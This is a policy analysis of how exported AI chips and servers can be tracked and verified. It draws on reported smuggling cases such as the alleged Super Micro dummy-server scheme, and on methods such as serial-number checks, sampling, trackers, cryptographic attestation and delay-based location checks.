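Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argued in 2025 that large AI systems are hard to divert. According to Quartz, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that the servers weighed "nearly two tons" and were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told lawmakers that diversion was "a fact". Huang has since acknowledged smuggling too. Bigger systems could still be easier to track than smaller ones.

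There is a good case that NVL72 racks are easier to track than smaller servers. A set of 2,304 chips fills 288 eight-chip servers but only 32 racks, so inspectors have far fewer machines to find. Each rack costs millions of dollars, which limits the number of buyers. Moving one takes lifting equipment and a specialist carrier, and running one takes liquid cooling and an unusually large power supply. Nine DGX H100 servers, which also hold 72 chips, draw up to 92 kilowatts, and Blackwell chips use more power each. Few buildings can supply that much to a single cabinet, so investigators have fewer places to search. The chips in an NVL72 also depend on the rack's switches to work as one machine, which gives a smuggler a reason to keep the rack together.

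The DeepSeek report supports part of this argument. The Decoder says the operation reportedly relied on eight-chip servers because they were easier to transport and maintain. If the smugglers could have chosen racks but avoided them, the racks' size was presumably an obstacle.

However, the weight matters less than it seems. A rack weighs nearly two US tons, or about 25 kilograms for each of its 72 chips. The eight-chip servers in the customs example weighed 170 kilograms each with packaging, or about 21 kilograms per chip. A rack is hard to move in one piece, but anyone who can take it apart can move it in smaller loads. NVIDIA builds its GB200 rack to be serviceable, and the rack's service manual (NVIDIA, 2025) has a section on components that customers can replace. Most of a rack's weight is in parts other than its accelerator chips. Quartz reports that smugglers have hidden chips in shipments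 labelled as tea or toys and packed them alongside live lobsters.

A large system can also be easy to locate and still serve a user the controls were meant to exclude. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 GB200 racks, containing 2,304 chips, from the Silicon Valley server maker Aivres to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which paid about $100 million. Indosat bought the racks after securing a customer for them, the Shanghai startup INF Tech. INF Tech rents computing power from Indosat, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

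Accounts of the Journal's investigation differ on where the racks are. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* says the servers arrived in China, which conflicts with the rental arrangement. If the racks are in Indonesia, as Tom's Hardware's account implies, they were not diverted. Lawyers told the Journal the deal was consistent with US export rules, and INF Tech said it complied with those rules and did no military research.

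This case is consistent with Huang's claim about tracking, since every rack could be at its recorded location and a perfect inspection would find all 2,304 chips. But a customer in Shanghai can use a machine in Indonesia without moving it, so tracking a rack's location can't establish who benefits from it. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, a similar sale would probably need a licence, because the chips exceed the limit for data centres that serve Chinese companies more than seven times over. To enforce that limit, BIS would need to know about the data centre's customers as well as its hardware.

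The Shanghai rack is a more direct test, because it was apparently in the wrong country. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell hardware in a data centre linked to Alice Huang, the former owner of Megaspeed (Free Malaysia Today, 2026, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). One system was a GB300 NVL72, a complete rack from the newest Blackwell generation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Shuoyao, the firm that pledged the rack for a loan, described its links with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

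It isn't yet certain that this is the rack Gigabyte sold to Malaysia. TechSpot reports that the serial numbers match, but Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) says the company is still investigating whether the two are the same. The match is between Chinese documents and Gigabyte's sales records, so someone would have to examine the hardware to be certain.

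If the documents are right, a system that weighs nearly two tons reached China, and the news reports came about a year after its sale. Nobody has said that its size alerted anyone who could have stopped it. It isn't clear whether the rack travelled whole or in pieces. There may be more equipment like it. TechSpot cites a Reuters report that companies linked to Alice Huang had pledged up to $270 million in AI computing equipment, much of it registered at the same data centre, though that total could include hardware that China was allowed to buy.

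The case also supports a weaker version of Huang's argument, since Gigabyte could trace one intact rack more easily than 72 loose modules. Large systems are probably harder to hide and easier to trace once found, but investigators still have to look for them. In this case, reporters found the rack through loan documents. Smugglers also gain more from each success, since one rack contains as many chips as nine servers.

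### Chips fixed to larger boards

Some of these problems come from the sockets that make modules easy to replace, and newer designs have fewer sockets. When a GPU "falls off the bus", the cause is often a loose connection or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling. Delta's A100s had ten such errors and 1,922 faults in the links between GPUs. The H100s in the one-piece GH200 modules had neither, though they were observed for a shorter period. At the A100 rate, they would have had about two bus errors in that time, so having none could be luck. But they would also have had more than 400 link faults. Cui and colleagues credit the tighter packaging and better driver software. With fewer connection faults, technicians would have fewer reasons to open the machine.

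When a part on a larger board does fail, though, more chips leave with it. An NVL72 rack holds its 72 chips in 18 trays of four. At the Delta rate, about one chip per rack fails every three years. If technicians replaced the whole tray each time, the share of racks with an outdated record after one year would still be 28%, but each fault would make four entries wrong instead of one. Three of the four chips would be healthy and could return to service in another rack after the repair. A faulty processor or network component could also lead technicians to remove a tray with four working chips, so trays would probably need replacing more often than chips fail.

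On the other hand, a tray is easier to track than four separate modules. The integrator or owner would need to record only 18 tray numbers per rack, and the tray's maker could keep the list of chips in each one. If NVIDIA supplies ready-built trays for its Vera Rubin systems, as it reportedly plans to, it would have that list from the start. The list would stay correct until someone replaced a chip. If NVIDIA or its contractors did those repairs, NVIDIA would also know when to update the list.

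## What server-level checks prove: labels, counts and trackers

A list of the modules in a server is useful only if someone compares it with the hardware. The easiest comparison uses the serial number on the outside of the case. Export officials call a government check of this kind "post-shipment verification". Server makers also audit their customers.

### What a matching label shows

Suppose an inspector visits the company that bought S-100 and finds a machine with that number on its label. The number is also on the integrator's packing list. The inspector now knows that a label with the right number is in the right building. To conclude that eight H100s are there too, the inspector has to assume that:

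- the label is the one the integrator attached to S-100, and nobody has copied or moved it
- the object under the label is a working server
- the server still contains eight H100s (and the original eight, if the aim is to trace particular chips)
- the buyer had no chance to alter the list
- the server will still be there after the inspector leaves

An honest buyer will usually meet all of these conditions, apart from the occasional repair. The difficulty is that a dishonest buyer can produce the same match. How much the inspector learns depends on how often a fake would pass:

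P(fake, given a match) = P(match, given a fake) × P(fake) ÷ P(match)

Suppose the inspector thought before the check that there was a 10% chance the unit was fake, and that labels on real servers match the list 99% of the time. If labels on fakes match just as often, the check leaves that chance at 10%. If only half of the fakes had a number from the list, a match would lower it to about 5%. Label checks can therefore catch careless smugglers and honest mistakes, but a mismatch raises suspicion much more than a match reduces it.

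A count is even weaker evidence. It can show that a buyer has 12 machines instead of 20, but it includes anything that looks like a server. If the crates in a warehouse are unopened, an inspector can count them but cannot confirm that they contain servers.

### The Super Micro case

The best-documented example of this problem is the federal case in New York over $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The account below comes from the indictment and consists of allegations, except where someone has admitted them. Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

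According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm ("Company-1") to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

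The company's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

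Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. *The dummy server and the chip war*, in The Next Web, calls this a six-week window, but the dates in the Justice Department's release are closer to three weeks apart. At about $266,000 per server, the price in the Georgia purchase order, $510 million would buy roughly 1,900 servers. The release quotes an FBI official as saying that the men diverted "hundreds of servers", which looks too low. The version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, quotes the same official as referring to "significant quantities" instead.

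In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were already in China and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* adds that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer.

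The Commerce Department carried out the second check in December. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for it by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas and putting the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded them doing this, and EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

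Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection. They have not publicly alleged that it succeeded, though the case is often told as one in which fake servers fooled the US government. It is clearer that both checks came late. The August audit took place about three months after the $510 million of servers allegedly left, and the Commerce inspection about seven months after, so even a perfect inspection would have found only that they were gone.

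### The count of 2,107 servers

EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the August audit. The number appears in neither of the Justice Department's releases, so this news report is its only source for now. It is consistent with the "thousands" of replicas mentioned in the releases, although the releases don't specify how many of the units on display were replicas.

A count of 2,107 servers is also plausible. At the Georgia price, they would cost about $560 million, a little more than the shipments in April and May and about 22% of everything Company-1 bought. The share would be larger if many of them were more expensive servers with B200s. At eight chips per server, the audit would have accounted on paper for 16,856 chips without anyone seeing them.

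Inspectors can check a count this large without relying on labels. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector with no serial numbers can still find a violation if the building obviously couldn't hold the chips that are supposed to be in it. Electricity is probably a better test than floor space. A DGX H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,107 similar machines would need up to 21 megawatts before cooling. The full $2.5 billion of purchases, around 9,400 servers at the Georgia price, would need nearly 100 megawatts. A company that has really installed that many servers has an electricity supplier, a large monthly bill and a building that gives off a lot of heat, all of which are harder to fake than labels.

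The alleged false leases suggest that somebody expected this question. Servers can sit in boxes for months before anyone installs them, as NVIDIA's chief executive told the Senate, so a warehouse full of idle servers doesn't prove wrongdoing, though it is a reason to open some of the boxes.

### What Sun has admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 as part of a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). A Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026), lists the offences as conspiracies to evade export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. The three conspiracy counts match the original charges, but the obstruction count is new. The plea agreement, which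 EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts. It makes the general account of the scheme more credible, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment, and it isn't a finding against anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the company's board. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors regard him as a fugitive.

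The date of Liaw's trial is uncertain. A judge moved it from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defence disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to Liaw (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). In August, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) still gave the date as March 2027. In December, EconoTimes reported that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027, which could be a new trial date or a separate hearing.

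Super Micro's independent directors finished their own investigation in August 2026. They found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. Gerut notes that the company published few details of the findings. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies.

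### Copied serial numbers

The idea of moving a serial number from one machine to another was public well before the August audit. In December 2024, The Information reported that NVIDIA had asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. According to its unnamed sources, smugglers had passed Super Micro's checks by duplicating the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attaching them to other servers.

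This differs from the Houston case, in which the label named an invented company. A copied number is genuine, so the integrator's sales records link it to a real sale to the customer under inspection. The better those records are, the more convincing the copy will look.

A copied number can be detected when it appears in two places. If one inspector reads "S-100" in Malaysia and another reads it in China the same week, at least one of the labels is false. A warranty claim from the wrong country could also reveal the duplication. But an inspector who visits one site can't detect a duplicate held elsewhere. Someone has to collect readings from many sites, and the second machine has to be found, which its owner will try to prevent.

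Opening the case would also help, because the modules in a machine with a copy of S-100's label wouldn't match S-100's build record.

### The Taiwan indictment

The case in Keelung, Taiwan, involved a stricter inspection rule and apparently no fake hardware. According to prosecutors, the rule requires company staff to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end AI servers. Yet 74 of the 130 B300 servers in the case reached China, according to the AP. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. If each server had eight chips, 592 chips reached China and 448 stayed in Taiwan.

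Prosecutors allege that an NVIDIA manager, whom they identify only by the surname Chang, was the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Other defendants allegedly created fake websites, falsified information and set up a company in Japan that handled eight of the servers. Eight is the largest purchase that requires no visit, but it is unclear from the reported charges whether the Japanese company ordered them together. NVIDIA said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro, which formerly employed two of the accused, said its own cooperation led to the arrests. The AP counts nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan counted eight on the day of the indictment.

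It isn't clear whether anybody made the required visits. A visit before a sale can't rule out a later resale, and neither can a customer review like the one in the Georgia case. A visit is also of little use if the person who approves the sale is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege here.

The investigations seem to have led NVIDIA to tighten its checks, a link Chen (2026) drew in July in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*.

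### False identities, false papers and insiders

These cases involve different kinds of failure, and better hardware identification would have fixed only some of them. In the table, "identity" means that a thing or person was not what it appeared to be. All entries are allegations or reports, except the offences Sun has admitted.

| Event | Kind of failure | Would checking module serial numbers have helped? |
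|---|---|---|
| Copied serial numbers, reported in 2024 | Identity of the server | Yes, with the build record |
| Replicas at the August 2025 audit | Identity of the server, and possibly an insider | Yes, if an independent person did the checking |
| Moved labels before the December 2025 inspection | Identity of the server | Yes |
| Broker posing as a law firm's assistant | Identity of a person | No |
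| False leases and end-user documents | Paperwork | No |
| Lifting of holds on shipments | Insider | No |
| Release of B300s in Taiwan | Insider | No |
| Fake websites in Taiwan | Paperwork | No |

The failures involving paperwork and insiders mostly came before the sale, and the failures to identify servers came later, during inspections. In the Super Micro case, the replicas hid a diversion that false documents had already made possible. Reading module numbers in August 2025 would probably have exposed the scheme and stopped later orders, but the $510 million of servers would already have been in China.

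Other US prosecutions are almost entirely about paperwork. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor never completed a property deal and bought GPUs bound for China. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, for which no licence was needed at the time, and appeared valid when the goods left, according to EconoTimes. The chips in such cases can be genuine, with correct labels and complete build records.

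### How many servers an inspector needs to test

Nobody will open 2,107 servers, so inspectors have to work with a sample. The sample can be surprisingly small if the test is good. Let f be the share of units that are fake and d the chance that the test recognises a fake when the inspector examines one. Each randomly chosen unit then exposes a fake with probability f × d, and the chance of finding at least one in n units is:

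chance of finding a fake = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n

If 10% of the units are fake and the test always recognises a fake, each randomly chosen unit has a 90% chance of passing. The chance that 28 units all pass is 0.9^28, or 5.2%. For 29 units it is 4.7%, so testing 29 gives slightly more than a 95% chance of finding a fake.

The test could be as simple as plugging the server in and checking that it starts and reports eight GPUs. A replica that doesn't work will fail every time, so d is 1, and testing 29 machines this way would probably find a fake. If the inspector only reads labels, and the fakes carry labels with the right numbers, d is 0. The formula then gives 1 − 1^n, which is zero for any n, so even reading all 2,107 labels would find no fakes.

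The next table gives the number of units needed for a 95% chance of finding a fake.

| Share of units that are fake | Test recognises every fake | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten | Recognises none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 | 59 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 | No number is enough |

If most of the units in Company-1's warehouses were replicas, as the allegations suggest, the auditors would have needed to switch on only a handful to find one. Fakes are much harder to detect at a site where they make up one server in a hundred, although such a site has also lost far fewer chips.

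The formula assumes a large number of units. In a small order, the inspector has to test a larger share of the units because there are so few fakes to find. If two of the 20 servers in S-100's order were fake, the inspector would have to test 16 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The inspector also has to choose which servers to check. If the host picks 29 servers, the result applies only to the ones the host wanted to show. The same is true if the host knows the selection a week ahead and has a few dozen real servers to move into place. The inspector can instead list every position in the warehouse, including the boxes at the bottom of the stack, and draw positions at random on the day of the inspection.

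Samples of documents have the same limits. In 2024, an internal investigation at Super Micro reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone was evading export controls. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was running at the time, according to the dates in the court records. If one in ten of the company's export transactions had been diversions, a random sample of 11 would have had a 31% chance of containing none. Convincing false papers would have raised the chance that reviewers found none.

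### What a tracker in the box follows

A tracking device can keep reporting between inspections for as long as its battery lasts. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to be diverted to China. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers. Apparently, most of the trackers were in the packaging and some were inside the servers.

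A tracker of this kind works out its position from satellite or mobile-phone signals and sends it over a phone network when it can. It has no connection to the chips and reports only its own location, which is that of the packing crate or chassis it is in. A tracker inside a chassis can show where M-5 is only as long as M-5 stays in that machine.

The Super Micro allegations show why it matters where a tracker is placed. Company-1 allegedly had the real servers repacked in unmarked boxes, and the brokers allegedly put replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. If the servers had arrived in those same boxes, a tracker in the packaging could have kept transmitting from a warehouse in Southeast Asia while the servers were in China.

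A tracker position in Shanghai is strong evidence that the shipment went there, but a position in Malaysia does little to show whether the servers are still in their crates. If a tracker stops reporting, the cause could be a flat battery, a steel container blocking the signal, or somebody finding the tracker.

Trackers can reveal diversion faster than the audits in the Super Micro case did. A tracker that crossed into China in May would have alerted investigators that month, well before the August audit. It could also have identified the warehouse and freight company along the way, helping prosecutors build a case. But someone has to suspect a shipment before it leaves, so trackers are best suited to investigating particular buyers. Using them on every server would be costly and rather conspicuous.

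### Better inspections

Avellar and Grunewald use the Super Micro case as a guide to what inspectors should look for. In the on-site inspection they describe, the company first submits its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, its receiving records, and the names and credentials of everyone who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check that the people they meet are the ones named, examine labels for signs of tampering, confirm the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and test whether the equipment works. They also take photographs that record the time and place.

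Most of these steps correspond to something in the indictment. Checking credentials would make it harder to pose as a lawyer's assistant, and testing whether the equipment works would expose a replica. That test seems the most valuable step because it doesn't depend on any document. Examining labels is less reliable, since an inspector may not be able to tell a carefully transferred label from an ordinary one with worn edges.

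The list of serial numbers is a weak point if it comes only from the company under inspection. BIS has its own licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these show the total a customer has received over time rather than what should be on site today. An independent list from the integrator would be better.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve it for high-risk exports. BIS is a small agency, and they think it would still be short of resources with the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027. They suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors, a system that doesn't exist yet. Outside auditors could also reduce the insider problem, because a company's sales managers would have less influence over who did the audit and which shipments went ahead.

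Video is cheaper, and Avellar and Grunewald propose two ways to use it. One is fixed cameras in the data centre, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to watch nuclear material. A certificate stored in each camera's hardware would prove its identity, and each camera would be in view of at least one other, which would record anyone interfering with it. Laser scanners could add a second record of movement around the equipment. The other is a live walkthrough, in which an employee carries a camera and an auditor directs the route. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, go to a particular rack or open a server.

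Avellar and Grunewald rate both as moderately effective. They worry mainly that AI could generate a convincing video of a data centre that doesn't exist, and the unpredictable requests are mostly a defence against that. This defence wouldn't have been enough in August 2025, because the alleged replicas were real objects in a real warehouse, and an authentic live video would have shown rows of boxes with the right labels. To detect replicas, the auditor would have had to ask somebody to open a randomly chosen machine and start it.

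Fixed cameras keep recording after the visit, so they could catch the removal of a server the following month, as long as it was in view. Neither form of video can find equipment at an undeclared site. Avellar and Grunewald cite the IAEA's experience in Iraq, where relying on facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA later began to use much broader information about each country. For AI servers, that could include sales records, electricity use and loan documents like those that led reporters to the rack in Shanghai.

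The serial numbers on chips and racks may be forged, so even a working server with the right numbers leaves some doubt. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial-number checks as a first screening, then confirming the result with a cryptographic test of the running chip. The cryptographic test takes longer and requires the server to have power.

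## Checking chips from inside a running server

The chips in a powered-on server can supply evidence about themselves without anyone opening the case. The weakest evidence is a number on a screen, which the operator could have typed, and the strongest is a signed reply that only one chip could have produced. Neither shows where the chip is unless someone also measures how long the reply takes.

### What a software inventory is worth

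The operator's monitoring software can list S-100's eight module serial numbers and UUIDs within seconds. For an honest operator, this list is better than a build record because it includes M-9 from the day a technician installs it.

An outsider has much less reason to trust the list. The numbers pass through a driver, an operating system and a reporting program on machines that the operator controls, and the inspector receives only text. A company that once had M-5 in a server also knows its serial number and UUID, and could still include them in a spreadsheet years after selling the module. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors save screenshots of the inventory records along with their photographs. The screenshots would be useful for comparison at the next visit, but they would be no more reliable than the list itself.

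To prove its identity, a chip has to do something that a person who merely knows its number can't do. Attestation makes this possible.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip, while the public key can be shared with anyone. The chip uses the private key and a message to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't feasibly produce a new signature. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, points out that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, its processors already contain the necessary key.

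Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that the chip with UUID U-5 is still working in S-100.

1. The inspector's computer picks a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the server.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature with a certificate, a short file that contains the chip's public key and carries NVIDIA's own signature.
3. The inspector's computer checks NVIDIA's signature on the certificate, using a public key that NVIDIA publishes for the purpose.
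4. It then uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the challenge.

The challenge must be new every time. If inspectors always sent the same number, an operator could record the chip's reply, sell the chip and play back the recording at the next inspection. A random 256-bit challenge has about 10^77 possible values, so in practice an old reply will never match a new challenge. The certificate matters because anyone can create a key pair on a laptop and sign challenges with it. NVIDIA won't have certified those keys, so the third step will fail.

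If every step succeeds, the inspector knows that a genuine NVIDIA chip with a particular key replied after the challenge went out. A replica can't reply, and a working server with a copy of S-100's label would fail the check if the inspector knew which eight chips to expect.

### What a valid reply leaves open

A reply looks the same whichever machine it comes from. If an inspector sends challenges to S-100's network address and receives eight valid replies, eight genuine chips are running somewhere, but they may not be in the chassis labelled S-100, or even in the same building.

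An inspector on site can largely close this gap by having the operator disconnect the server from the network and then connecting a laptop directly to it. If the eight chips still reply, they are almost certainly inside the case. A remote inspector can't do this. Blackwell chips can report the serial number of their chassis, but that number is unverified unless the chip includes it in what it signs.

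Attestation also can't establish who owns a chip, because the key stays the same when somebody sells or rents the chip. The key belongs to the chip and not the server, so there is no reason for the certificate to include S-100's serial number. Connecting a valid reply to an invoice still takes records that link the key to M-5 and M-5 to S-100.

### Working out distance from delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. In a delay-based location check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge and times the reply. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. Because the signal has to go there and back, the limit is:

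greatest distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark server, and each additional millisecond adds 100 kilometres to that limit.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and S-100 belongs in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the whole Chinese mainland and even the southern island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Radio links and some special fibres carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Hainan.

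Real replies are slower than the formula suggests because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A reply after 60 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur, and an operator can also slow a reply on purpose. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark server, but a slow one is very weak evidence that it is far away. With labels, by contrast, a mismatch was more informative than a match.

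Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private lines could make a chip seem closer than it is. This is a risk for checks that estimate distance from typical internet speeds, but much less of one for checks that use the physical limit on signal speed. They also warn that anyone who gains control of a landmark server can falsify its measurements. As precautions, they suggest placing many landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion and registering each chip at a specific location.

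Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would have to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. Computing the signature could take longer than that, and the check would then fail even for a chip in the next room unless the inspector could reliably subtract the computing time.

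The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles is 32 kilometres, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. At that accuracy, a check can identify a city but not a building, so it could miss a chip's move to another company's data centre nearby.

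### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network estimate assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, an IAPS estimate that Transformer also reports. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 47 servers at the price in the Georgia purchase order. The network could cost less, since the researchers who demonstrated the method on H100s used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks.

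These figures cover firmware and landmark servers, but not the staff who would follow up when a chip fails to reply. Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks as a continuous first test and send inspectors, or ask for video, when something looked wrong. Of their six location checks, this is the only one they rate as both highly effective and not invasive. The demonstration on H100s was "rudimentary", though, so the effectiveness rating is a judgement about a system that nobody has yet run on a large scale against determined smugglers.

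### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has a system that works partly this way. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. The tool could also indicate which country the chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

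The system now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It uses communication delays and telemetry, the readings a server sends about its own condition, to assess whether the GPUs are at authorised locations. Telemetry from a customer's machine is self-reported, so the result is more convincing if it also depends on signed replies.

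*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the location requirement NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 makes Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool had been optional for these companies. It is free, and Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. NVIDIA is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

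The change matters because voluntary monitoring mostly attracts customers with nothing to hide. A company that refuses to install the tool when required gives NVIDIA a reason to stop supplying it, as Megaspeed did when it refused an inspection. But 100,000 GPUs is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. A smuggler's customer in China is also very unlikely to install the software.

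### Chips that do not reply

A chip needs power and a network connection to reply to a challenge, so an inspector gets no reply from a chip in a crate, on a shelf of spares or in a switched-off server. Avellar and Grunewald accept that their method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. This gap can last for months while servers sit in their boxes, and it includes the stage when the Super Micro servers allegedly left for China.

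A missing reply can still be useful if somebody is expecting one. If Company-1, the buyer in that case, had been required to get a valid reply from every chip within 90 days of delivery, eight chips would have failed to reply for each replica server in its warehouses. The auditors could have learned this without visiting. Regular checks could also have exposed the alleged dismantling of servers for DeepSeek, which reportedly took place after inspectors had left, because several thousand chips would have stopped replying at about the same time.

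A missing reply can also have an innocent cause. The server may be under repair, or the data centre may have lost power. Some operators keep sensitive machines off the internet, and others may refuse checks because of privacy law or promises to their own customers. If chips fail to reply only for short periods, a deadline with some slack will deal with most of these cases. If an operator refuses every check, the inspector can either visit the site or stop further sales.

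The method therefore can't find a chip in Shanghai if its owner keeps it offline. It can show that the chip isn't replying from its expected location, but only if that location is on record.

### Recognising a chip without its key

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to steal the key stored inside it, which would let another device reply in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using hardware fingerprints instead of keys. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and a fingerprint is a set of measurements that captures the small differences. Since these differences are in the hardware, there would be no stored secret to steal.

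The proof of concept recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in "small-scale tests". This is encouraging, but "up to" means that 100% was the best result, and even a perfect score in a small test can't rule out a fairly high error rate. With 30 correct identifications out of 30, for example, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, by the same arithmetic as for samples of servers.

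Recognition also gets harder as the number of chips grows. Among 20 GPUs there are 190 pairs that the method might confuse, while among the 100,000 covered by Fleet Intelligence there are about five billion. An inspector checking only whether a chip is the one that used to be in M-5 has an easier task, because it takes one comparison. In either case, someone would have to measure each chip before its sale, and the fingerprint would have to survive years of heat and wear. The chip must also be running, so the method can't identify chips in crated servers.

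### What the Chip Security Act would require

Everything described so far is either voluntary or a condition of sale. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory for exported AI hardware. The original House text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered product (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

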